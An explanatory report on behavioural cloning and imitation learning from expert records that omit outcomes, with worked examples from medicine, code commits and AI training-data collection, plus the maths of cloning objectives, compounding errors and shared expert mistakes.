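# Learning From Expert Records That Omit the Outcomes

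## What does a record of expert decisions contain, and what does it leave out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a model on records of competent people doing a job so that it learns to do the same. They use it for jobs that nobody can write down as rules, such as driving in traffic or deciding which patients can go home. This is safer than letting an untrained model practice on real patients, and chatbots and coding assistants first learned much of what they can do this way.

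Many records of expert decisions include the situation the expert faced and what the expert did, but not the outcome. If the experts had both sound and harmful habits, a model trained on these records learns the harmful ones as readily as the sound ones, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

### The parts of a record

An emergency doctor near the end of a night shift sees a man of 58 with chest pain. The doctor has the man's age, his account of the pain, a heart tracing and one blood test, and none of it looks alarming. The doctor discharges him with a note to see his family doctor within the week, and never hears of him again.

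The *situation* is all the information the doctor had when deciding. The *action* is the discharge; admitting the man or holding him for a second blood test would have been other actions. A visit usually contains several steps (order the tracing, read it, order the blood test, decide), and the recorded sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end is a *trajectory*. A *demonstration log* is a record of the situations experts faced and the actions they took, such as a hospital's collection of a few hundred thousand trajectories.

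A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, often written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ and situation $s$. For patients like this one, the doctor's policy might be to discharge 80%, hold 15% for a second test and admit 5%. The doctor has never written this rule down and may not know the numbers. A trained model is also a policy, in a form that a computer can run.

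An action's *outcome* is whatever happened afterward that helps show whether the action was good. Here it is whether the man had a heart attack in the following weeks. An *outcome label* is a recorded value of the outcome, attached to one action or to a whole trajectory, such as a field reading "alive at 30 days". The man's outcome exists even though the log has no label for it.

A *reward* is a number that scores an action or its result, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase the total reward. A reward can be based on an outcome, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a hospital could give one point for every discharged patient still alive after 30 days, which is a reward based on outcomes. It could also have a senior colleague grade each discharge note out of ten and use that grade as the reward, without recording any outcome.

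*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two kinds of feedback that a human expert can give a learning system. The expert can evaluate the system's behavior, giving positive rewards for desirable actions and negative rewards for undesirable ones, and reinforcement learning uses these rewards. The expert can also demonstrate the task, and imitation learning uses the difference between the demonstration and what the system does. Both kinds of feedback come from the expert's judgment, and neither has to include the outcome. If most emergency doctors underestimate the danger of a certain kind of chest pain, a senior colleague who grades their decisions probably underestimates it too.

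### Copying by prediction

Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. For each situation in the log, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, and the training program adjusts the model to make the expert's action slightly more probable. The program often goes through the whole log many times. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique used to train a program to label photographs, with the expert's action as the label.

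Such training is *outcome-blind*, meaning that its objective (the quantity that training is designed to improve) contains no information about outcomes. If the man with chest pain had died at home the next morning, his row in the log would be the same, and training would push the model just as strongly toward discharging the next patient like him.

Even when a log contains the consequences of a decision, training may not use them to evaluate that decision. If the doctor gives fluids and the patient's blood pressure rises, the new reading goes into the record as part of the next situation. Cloning uses that reading to predict what the doctor did next, not to judge whether giving fluids was a good idea.

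Fine-tuning a language model on human-written answers is the same procedure under another name. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Say a company pays lawyers to write model answers to ten thousand legal questions:

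- The situation is the question plus whatever part of the answer is already on the page.
- The action is the next token.
- The trajectory is the complete answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on a lawyer's answers raises the probability of each token the lawyer wrote. The term obscures the method's similarity to other ways of learning from expert decisions. If a client followed one of those answers and lost in court, the tokens in the record would be the same, and training would still raise their probability.

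Records of experts using software tools work the same way. In this setting, an *agent* is a language model that operates a computer by issuing commands. An expert's record consists of a request, a command, the computer's reply, the next command, and so on until the task ends. The situation is everything up to the present moment, and the action is the next command. The computer's replies are real consequences of the expert's commands, but training uses them as context for the next prediction. If an expert deletes the wrong file and the computer confirms the deletion, that command counts as much in training as any other.

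### Five ways an outcome goes missing

"The outcome is missing" can describe five quite different conditions, and the repair for one of them may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a record omits the outcome because nobody measured it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, uses the hypothetical case of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The robot can complete every washing motion and leave the cup dirty, so "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion." Similarly, a closed gripper does not confirm that the robot is holding the cup. A log of joint angles and motor commands from a thousand washes would not show how many cups came out clean. If nobody inspected the cups, there are no results to find, and someone has to start inspecting them.

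Sometimes the outcome is recorded in another database. Three days after his discharge, the man with chest pain collapses at work, and an ambulance takes him to a different hospital. That hospital has a full record of his heart attack, while the first has only a discharge note. Connecting the two files requires permission and a way to match them, since they may not share a patient number.

An outcome can also be missing because observation ended before it occurred or was discovered, which statisticians call *censoring*. For example, a programmer's change passes review in March, researchers copy the project's history in April, and users discover in June that the change has been corrupting their files. The April copy has no record of the problem, so a careless reader could assume the change was successful.

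The decision itself can prevent the outcome from being observed. Suppose the doctor considers a scan for blocked arteries and decides against it. The patient either has a blockage or does not, but only patients who were scanned have a result on file. Outcomes that are observed only when the expert decides one way are called *selective labels*. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help much, because the doctor's judgment still determines which cases have a recorded outcome.

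Finally, the outcome may belong to an action nobody took. What would have happened to the man if the doctor had kept him overnight is a *counterfactual outcome*, and no database records it. Records of similar patients whom other doctors admitted can support an estimate, depending on the log's *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the situations and actions a new policy would produce. If no doctor in the log ever admitted such a patient, the records can't support an estimate, and somebody has to run an experiment or build a simulator.

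One decision can have several of these problems at once. If a clerk tracks down the discharged man and finds him healthy, the hospital learns the outcome of sending him home, but not whether a night's observation would have served him better. For many decisions, that comparison is what a hospital wants to know.

### A log of 74 million code changes

Software offers some of the largest demonstration logs, because programmers save their work as *commits*, which are recorded changes to a project's code. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes how the Chinese technology company ByteDance used commits to train a family of openly available coding models. The team collected 74 million commits from 140,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A project qualified if it had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users), 10 forks (copies that others made to work on), 100 commits and 100 days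 of maintenance activity.

Each record holds the programmer's message describing the change, the patch (the lines added and removed), the merge status (whether the change went into the project) and a snapshot of the code before the change. The team turned every commit into a prediction exercise. The model receives the message, the project's introductory file, its directory structure and the five files that a text-search formula ranks as most relevant, and must predict which files the programmer modified and how. After removing duplicates, the team had about 100 billion tokens. For this report's purposes the exercise is behavioral cloning, though ByteDance classes it as pretraining, because the model learns to predict an expert's action from the situation the expert faced.

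The team's account of the commit data doesn't mention using anything that happened to a commit afterwards, such as later bug reports, failed tests, or another programmer having to undo the change. Merge status is the closest thing to an outcome, but it reflects somebody's decision to accept the change, normally before the change has seen much use, and the prediction exercise as described doesn't use it. The thresholds for stars and forks carry faint information about results, since people tend to bookmark software that works for them. But they apply to whole projects, so they don't separate good commits from bad ones within a project.

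ByteDance also used language models to filter its data for quality. For ordinary code files, it had DeepSeek-V2-Chat score 222,066 examples from 0 to 10 on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of all files. The scoring instructions also ask for code free of logical errors, and a good model will catch some of these by reading, but ByteDance did not run the programs as part of the scoring.

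The team includes a short Python function as a warning about human judgments of code quality, and it shows why running the code would matter. According to its comments, the function should give the message "Freezing" for temperatures below zero. The code requires a number that is both below 0 and above 1, so the message can never appear. The function looks well organized, but running it with a temperature of −5 would immediately reveal the fault.

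The log contains some of the missing outcomes. The team values commits partly because they capture bug fixes, and a bug fix often shows that an earlier commit by someone else was faulty. Training on each commit separately loses that connection. The model learns from some commits how programmers introduce faults and from others how they repair them, and the training treats both as equally good examples.

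### Copying and reward in 2026

Developers of all leading language models now add reinforcement learning to cloning. Even the small *Seed-Coder* family has a reasoning version that went through reinforcement learning after the prediction stages. The supply of rewards limits this second step. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes software engineering as the exception among professions. A computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such objective test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy.

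AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of. The article follows a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost work to ChatGPT and then took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. On one project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

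The ideal answers are demonstrations that a model can learn to copy. The lists of criteria can serve as a reward, which lets training go beyond pure copying. Neither includes outcomes, since nobody in the process that 凤凰网 describes runs the advertisement and counts the sales.

Other companies have tried to record work as it happens. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen, Reuters reported in *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The stated purpose was to improve models at tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a spokesman said the models "need real examples of how people actually use them". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff more broadly that AI systems improve through exposure to skilled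 people doing their work, according to Quartz (2026).

Missing outcome labels hardly matter for dropdown menus, because a wrong click usually shows on the next screen. They matter much more for the decisions that the clicks carry out. A recording of an employee approving an invoice captures the approval but not the fraud investigation that happens six months later on someone else's screen. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a richer signal in a staff memo seen by Reuters. He wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". A human correction shows that an expert thought an action was bad, which a demonstration alone does not, but it is still an opinion formed at the time.

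The program did not run for long. Meta halted it on June 22 after sensitive staff data turned out to be readable across the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it. The program was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The episode is therefore good evidence of what a large developer wanted to collect, but it doesn't show how such data affects a model.

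WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* describes contractors giving OpenAI real assignments from current or former workplaces. Each submission pairs the original request with the file the contractor delivered, which in the terms above is a situation and an action. WIRED, which obtained the underlying records, describes the material as a human baseline for evaluating models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says it is also used for training, but that article relies on WIRED's, so WIRED's account deserves more weight. If the files did go into training, the request and deliverable alone would not show whether the client used the work or threw it away.

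Hundreds of thousands of people in India film themselves cutting hair or doing chores to help train robots, according to BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, a summary of an October 2026 BBC report. They earn $5 to $10 for eight to ten hours of recorded work, and the footage goes to technology companies and research labs. Some of these videos will show the outcome, such as a finished haircut, but a video of someone washing dishes may not show whether the dishes are clean.

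## What does a model learn when it sees actions but no outcomes?

Behavioral cloning trains a model without using outcomes, and a short calculation shows that the model learns how often experts take each action in each situation.

### The cloning objective

Suppose a log holds $N$ decisions, where $s_i$ is the situation in decision number $i$ and $a_i$ is the action the expert took. Cloning searches for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

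$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term is a penalty for one decision. The penalty is zero if the model gave the expert's action a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Engineers call the total the *log loss*.

Now take 100 records of the same situation, in which experts chose action A 90 times and action B 10 times. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the loss is $-90 \log p - 10 \log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $90/p = 10/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.9$. The model with the lowest possible loss picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, just as the experts did. For any number of actions, the optimum is

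$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ counts the records of situation $s$ and $n(s,a)$ counts those in which the expert chose $a$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use the same fact: minimizing log loss means reproducing the experts' observed action frequencies wherever the log has data.

Neither formula contains a term for outcomes, so the loss can penalize a model for choosing better actions. If B is the better action and a model chooses it 90% of the time, its average penalty per record rises from 0.33 to 2.08.

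A neural network uses the same parameters for many similar situations instead of storing separate counts for each, so it only approximates how often the experts chose each action. Where the log has only one record of a situation, the network extrapolates from similar ones. Its differences from the experts' habits come from its structure and don't depend on which actions worked.

The log-probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps splits into three parts:

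$$\log P(\tau) = \log P(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The last sum describes what the actions led to, such as the rise in blood pressure after the doctor gave fluids. Cloning fits only the middle sum.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose doctors treat an infection with drug A in 90% of cases and drug B in 10%. In world 1, A cures 80% of patients and B cures 60%. In world 2, the rates are swapped. The doctors prescribe the same way in both worlds, perhaps because an influential professor recommended A decades ago and nobody has counted cures since. They give B when the pharmacy runs out of A, so the choice of drug doesn't depend on how sick the patient is.

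A hospital in each world exports a log of patients and prescriptions that omits whether the patients were cured. The probability of any particular log depends on who falls ill and what doctors prescribe, which are the same in both worlds. Reading the log therefore cannot change anyone's estimate of which world they are in, however many records it contains. A model trained on the log will be the same in both worlds.

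That model cures $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 78\%$ of patients in world 1 and $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 62\%$ in world 2.

| Policy | Cured in world 1 | Cured in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the doctors (90% A, 10% B) | 78% | 62% |
| Always A | 80% | 60% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 70% | 70% |
| Always B | 60% | 80% |

In world 2 the clone does worse than a coin flip. Engineers often set a trained model to always take its most probable action, which here means always prescribing A. This policy gains two points in world 1 and loses two in world 2.

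A better algorithm would not help, because it would receive the same input in both worlds. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, infers a reward that would explain the experts' behavior. If it is set up on the assumption that the doctors usually choose well, it will rank A as better in both worlds and be wrong in one of them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a way for inverse reinforcement learning to do consistently better than the expert, but it requires some knowledge of the form of the reward. In the infection example, that knowledge would have to come from outside the log.

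A modest number of outcomes would settle the matter. With 100 recorded outcomes for each drug, the hospital should see about 80 cures for the better one and 60 for the worse. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.063,$$

so a gap of 0.20 is more than three standard errors. The worse drug would match or beat the better one by luck in about one such comparison in a thousand. With only 20 outcomes per drug, it would do so about one time in ten. Because the doctors rarely prescribe B, the hospital would need to follow roughly 1,000 patients to get 100 outcomes for it, or it could look up 100 patients from each group. The comparison works only because the doctors ignored severity when choosing. If they had saved B for the sickest patients, the raw cure rates could mislead.

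### What cloning guarantees

Cloning guarantees results close to the experts' if the model has the same information they had, is flexible enough to represent their policy, and has enough data.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state a version of this that builds on a 2024 theorem by Dylan Foster and colleagues. Let $r$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a complete trajectory, such as whether a finished program is correct. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the clone. Then

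$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average under a policy and $D$ is the *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their trajectories. If training selects the clone from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies that includes the expert's, using $n$ trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

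With 100,000 trajectories, $10^{20}$ candidate policies and a 1% chance of failure, $D$ is at most about 0.03. The clone's success rate is then at most about three percentage points below the experts'.

Training doesn't require knowing $r$, because two policies that produce nearly the same trajectories get nearly the same average on any score, including scores nobody has thought of yet. This is why cloning works so well when the experts are good.

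The same reasoning applies to harm. If $r$ is 1 when a patient is injured and 0 otherwise, the clone's injury rate will also be within about three points of the experts'. More data brings the clone closer to the experts, whether it was doing better or worse than them. In world 2, a larger log brings the clone's cure rate closer to 62%, so no amount of data will bring it to 80%.

The condition about information matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots to copy an expert controller. The expert had access to the exact state of the simulation, while the robots had only a short window of recent observations. Copying became less competitive with reinforcement learning as the team added noise to the motors. Human experts also often know things that the log omits, which can make even a sound decision dangerous to copy.

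### How small errors compound

A person demonstrating driving stays near the middle of the lane, so the log contains few views from the edge of the road. If a model trained to copy the driver steers slightly wrong, the car soon nears the edge. The model has little data on what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to an assumption of ordinary supervised learning, that a model will face the same kinds of cases in use as in training. A clone's own actions determine which situations it meets later, so the assumption fails. They proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

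$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, each costing at most 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the clone's error rate in situations the expert's behavior produces.

Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal derivation that assumes the worst case, in which one mistake ruins every step from then on. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the remaining $T-t+1$ steps are then lost. When $\varepsilon$, the error rate per step, is 1%, a task of 10 steps loses about half a step on average and a task of 100 steps loses about 37, so a task ten times as long loses about seventy times as much. If each mistake ruined only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

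Many tasks are more forgiving, because a driver who drifts can steer back. What the clone needs is data on how to recover. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to collect it:

1. Train a clone on the expert's trajectories.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations, and add the answers to the data.
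4. Train again on everything, and repeat.

With DAgger, the total damage grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square, provided an expert could recover from any single mistake with only a small, fixed loss. It beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* But DAgger supplies only more of the expert's recommendations, not outcomes. A doctor in world 2, asked about a patient the clone was treating, would still recommend A nine times out of ten.

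The 2024 theorem gives a bound on $D$ that does not include the length of the task. Adding the log loss over every step gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the experts' whole sequence of actions, so cloning in effect fits complete trajectories. A longer trajectory also contains more decisions to learn from, which can lower the error rate per step, whereas the older bound took that rate as given.

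Two differences in setup explain most of the apparent conflict between this and another result by Rajaraman and colleagues. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the length, even if it can question the expert during training. First, they add up rewards over all the steps, whereas the score $r$ is at most 1 for the whole trajectory, and this alone accounts for one factor of length. Second, each situation in their setting is separate, so a learner that reaches a new one has no information about what the expert would do there. This accounts for most of the remaining difference. The 2024 bound stays small only if the set of candidate policies stays manageable as tasks get longer, for example because the model uses the same parameters at every step.

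It also assumes that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when none does, as when a small model copies a large one. They compared the trained model's squared distance from the expert with the best candidate's. For cloning, the ratio between the two can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and they proved that no training objective that adds up a loss for each step can do fundamentally better. Ignoring constants, if the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, a model trained to write 1,000-token answers could end up at 0.1. One statistical method avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

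### Robots and continuous actions

Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. A clone can exactly match a doctor's choice between two drugs, but a clone of a driver will always get the steering angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Their result covers clones that respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation, and it holds even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In one simulated system they designed to be difficult, random commands ended up working better than every trained policy.

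Robots trained by cloning nevertheless perform well, and engineers have found several ways around the problem. One is *action chunking*, in which the model predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of it before taking another observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly all leading robot policies use it. They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time did as well as those that used chunking if they acted on an observation from several steps earlier. Acting on older observations reduces compounding errors, probably because those observations don't yet reflect the latest small error.

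Another approach is to round continuous actions to a limited set of values, so that a language-model architecture can predict them like words. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the rounding errors need not grow exponentially if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

Lazzati and colleagues also found that the human operators' actions were easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, which they attribute partly to delays in how people respond. A clone that predicts these operators well therefore learns to reproduce their delays as well as their skill.

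All 50 demonstrations of each task had succeeded, so a robot that copied them more closely usually performed better. Research on compounding errors generally measures how far the clone falls short of the expert. Eliminating that shortfall would still leave the clone in world 2 at 62%.

### Copying doctors does not solve the problem of treatment

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, makes the corresponding argument about medicine. In this account, choosing a treatment means finding the policy

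$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(T, X)],$$

where $X$ is the patient's characteristics, $T$ is the treatment, and $U$ is the patient's *utility*, a number for how good the result is for that particular person. (Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, which may differ from the expert's.) Solving this requires an estimate of what would happen if a doctor gave each treatment. Imitation minimizes the mismatch between the model's policy and the policy of the doctors in the data, which is behavioral cloning again. Utility appears in the first problem and is absent from the second.

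Weisenthal's running example is statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A good decision about whether to prescribe them depends on the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. It also depends on how much the drug would reduce the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and on how the patient feels about side effects such as muscle damage. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol level alone.

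Suppose two patients visit these doctors. One is a healthy 40-year-old whose cholesterol is slightly above the cutoff. The other is a 68-year-old smoker with high blood pressure whose cholesterol is slightly below it. The doctors treat only the first patient, though the second is far more likely to have a heart attack and probably has more to gain from treatment. A model trained to imitate these doctors would do the same.

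A language model trained on medical notes could make this harder to notice. Weisenthal considers a model that reads the first part of a note, with the patient's history and test results, and learns to write the treatment plan. It would learn to use medical vocabulary fluently, and if the original notes discussed evidence, its plans would too. Weisenthal calls this impression of medical competence "a facade". A plan can cite a trial correctly and still recommend whatever the local doctors usually did.

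The argument is conceptual and uses no patient data. It shows that imitation cannot correct bad practice, but not how common bad practice is. If doctors already prescribed statins optimally, a model that copied them perfectly would solve the treatment problem. Weisenthal accepts that imitation can reflect evidence when the doctors used evidence, and that departing from standard practice has its own dangers. For these reasons, Weisenthal also considers objectives that combine imitation with utility.

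### Are expert choices evidence of what works?

Experts do not choose at random, so someone could reasonably object that a drug that 90% of doctors prescribe is probably the better one. The two-world example ruled out this inference by assuming that doctors had the same habits in both worlds. If the doctors in world 2 had counted cures, many would have switched to B.

The objection is correct to the extent that outcomes shaped the experts' choices. Let $q$ be the probability that a profession settles on the better of two drugs, and suppose the two worlds are equally likely. Given that most doctors prescribe A, the probability of being in world 1 is $q$. If doctors have had good feedback and $q$ is 0.9, the clone's expected cure rate is $0.9 \times 78\% + 0.1 \times 62\% = 76.4\%$, compared with 70% from flipping a coin. If the habit came from fashion or an old textbook and $q$ is 0.5, the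 clone's expected cure rate is 70%, the same as flipping a coin.

A bigger log does not raise $q$. Ten million prescriptions from doctors who all trained on the same textbook show their shared habit very precisely, but that habit counts as roughly one piece of evidence about which drug is better. Doctors in another country who had independently chosen A would add more evidence than another ten million records from the first group.

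Nobody can determine $q$ from the log either. It depends on how the experts formed their habit, and in particular on whether they found out what happened to their patients. An anesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, but the emergency doctor who discharged the man with chest pain never heard of him again. Even doctors who see results can draw the wrong lesson from them. As Weisenthal points out, if the patients who go without statins are sicker to begin with, a doctor who watches them do badly may overestimate the drug's benefit.

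## Which expert habits does a model inherit?

Experts in some professions get much worse feedback than experts in others, so their records contain far more uncorrected mistakes. How these mistakes affect a model depends on whether they vary from one expert to the next or all go in the same direction.

### Why experts keep bad habits

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) retells his example of each. In the kind environment, a weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. In the wicked one, an emergency doctor may know just as much as the forecaster but often doesn't find out whether a judgment was right.

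Larrick and Feiler write in their handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that even with good feedback, experience can teach people accurately only when the task itself is predictable. Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached much the same view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, though they started from opposite positions, Kahneman from research on errors in human judgment and Klein from research on the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. Chance can still affect individual outcomes in such an environment. A good poker player loses many hands, but better moves still win more money over thousands of them.

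Biased feedback can be worse than none. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, although bleeding was more likely to harm them than to help. Many patients would have died anyway, and each one who recovered after being bled seemed to confirm that the treatment worked. A log of their decisions would have shown experienced doctors agreeing with each other.

Modern hospitals have a milder form of the problem. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 doctors at two American teaching hospitals for *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*. The doctors had taken over 618 patients from colleagues who were finishing a week or two on duty. About four days after the handover, the new and previous doctors had been in touch about only 107 of the patients (17%). In more than half of those cases, the previous doctor had started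 the conversation.

The new doctors changed the diagnosis or the treatment plan for 169 patients. In 119 of these cases, or 70%, they had not told the previous doctor. Some thought the case was uninteresting, some had a colleague on vacation, and one said it would be uncomfortable to tell the boss he was wrong.

The pattern of who got feedback is more worrying than the overall rate. The odds that the previous doctor got news were about 22 times higher if they had asked for it, and three times higher if they had seemed unsure. After allowing for these two factors, Bowen and colleagues found no clear sign that changing a decision made contact more likely. The feedback therefore went mainly to doctors who already had doubts, though doctors who were confident and wrong may have needed it more.

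The 17% figure is somewhat low as a measure of what doctors learn. Some look up their former patients' charts, and some conversations may have happened after the interview. A changed plan also doesn't prove that the first plan was a mistake, since patients' conditions change. But these doctors worked in the same group and would see each other again. Doctors at different hospitals have less chance to learn what happened to their former patients, unless the hospitals have a system that sends outcomes back to clinicians.

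### Slips and shared errors

Suppose experts face 1,000 cases and must choose between two actions in each. In 900 of the cases, each expert chooses correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes, called *slips*, are independent. For example, one doctor misreads a number and another is in a hurry. In the other 100 cases, every expert chooses wrongly because they all learned the same mistaken rule. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that most experts make in the same kind of case.

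The experts are right in 72% of cases. With enough data, a clone that chooses each action as often as they did will also be right in 72%. A clone that always takes the experts' most common action does much better:

| | Correct | Slips | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| Clone that matches the experts' frequencies | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| Clone that always takes the most common action | 900 | 0 | 100 |

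The last clone was trained without outcomes, but it is right in 90% of cases, and every mistake it still makes is a shared error. Slips are in the minority in each kind of case, so apart from shared errors, the most common action is the correct one.

The improvement makes clones harder to test. Without outcomes, engineers usually count how often a clone matches the experts' decisions in records they kept out of training. The clone in the last row matches the expert in 720 of the 900 ordinary cases and in all 100 cases where the experts share an error, so it scores 82%. A flawless model would match the expert in the same 720 ordinary cases and in none of the other 100, so it would score 72%, ten points below the clone that repeats every shared error. A panel of experts voting on the right answer would not fix this, because the panel would vote for the shared error too.

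The example is a friendly one, since experts were either mostly right or all wrong. More generally, let $p(s)$ be the proportion of experts who choose correctly in situation $s$. With two possible actions,

$$\text{accuracy when matching frequencies} = \mathbb{E}[p(s)],$$

$$\text{accuracy when taking the most common action} = \Pr\left(p(s) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A clone that always takes the experts' most common action can be less accurate than the experts themselves. Suppose 90% of experts are right in 40% of situations, while in the remaining 60%, 45% are right and 55% make the same mistake. The experts' overall accuracy is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 63\%$. The clone is right only 40% of the time, because it always makes the majority's mistake in the other situations. Copying the majority therefore removes minority errors but makes majority errors universal, and nobody can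 tell from the log alone which effect is larger.

### Models that outperform the people they copy

A model fitted to experts' judgments can be more accurate than the experts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted simple formulas to their judgments, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists.

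A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write a psychologist's judgment as $J = M + e$, where $M$ is the fitted formula's prediction and $e$ is whatever the formula fails to capture, such as mood or inattention. If $e$ has no relation to the truth $T$, then

$$\text{corr}(J, T) = \text{corr}(M, T) \times \text{corr}(J, M).$$

If the formula correlates 0.4 with the truth and the psychologist's judgments correlate 0.8 with the formula, the psychologist's correlation with the truth is 0.32. The formula is more accurate because it applies the psychologist's weights consistently. But if the psychologist gives too much weight to one test score, the formula will too. The formula can also be less accurate than the psychologist if $e$ includes something useful that the psychologist noticed and the test scores don't capture.

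Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for the same effect in chess. They started from about a billion games played on the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. (A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% of the available game points.) The models learned to predict the next characters in a written list of moves, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

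The team then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable options. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with its predicted probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500.

At a temperature of 1, a perfect clone can't outscore the best expert, at least in the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues analyze, where every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. The clone's average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature turns the clone into a majority vote of the experts.

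In games played by the weakest model, choosing moves at a temperature near 0 instead of 1 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the usual picture of a weak player, who plays reasonably for a while and then makes a terrible move. If different players blunder in different positions, the most common move in each position is usually not a blunder.

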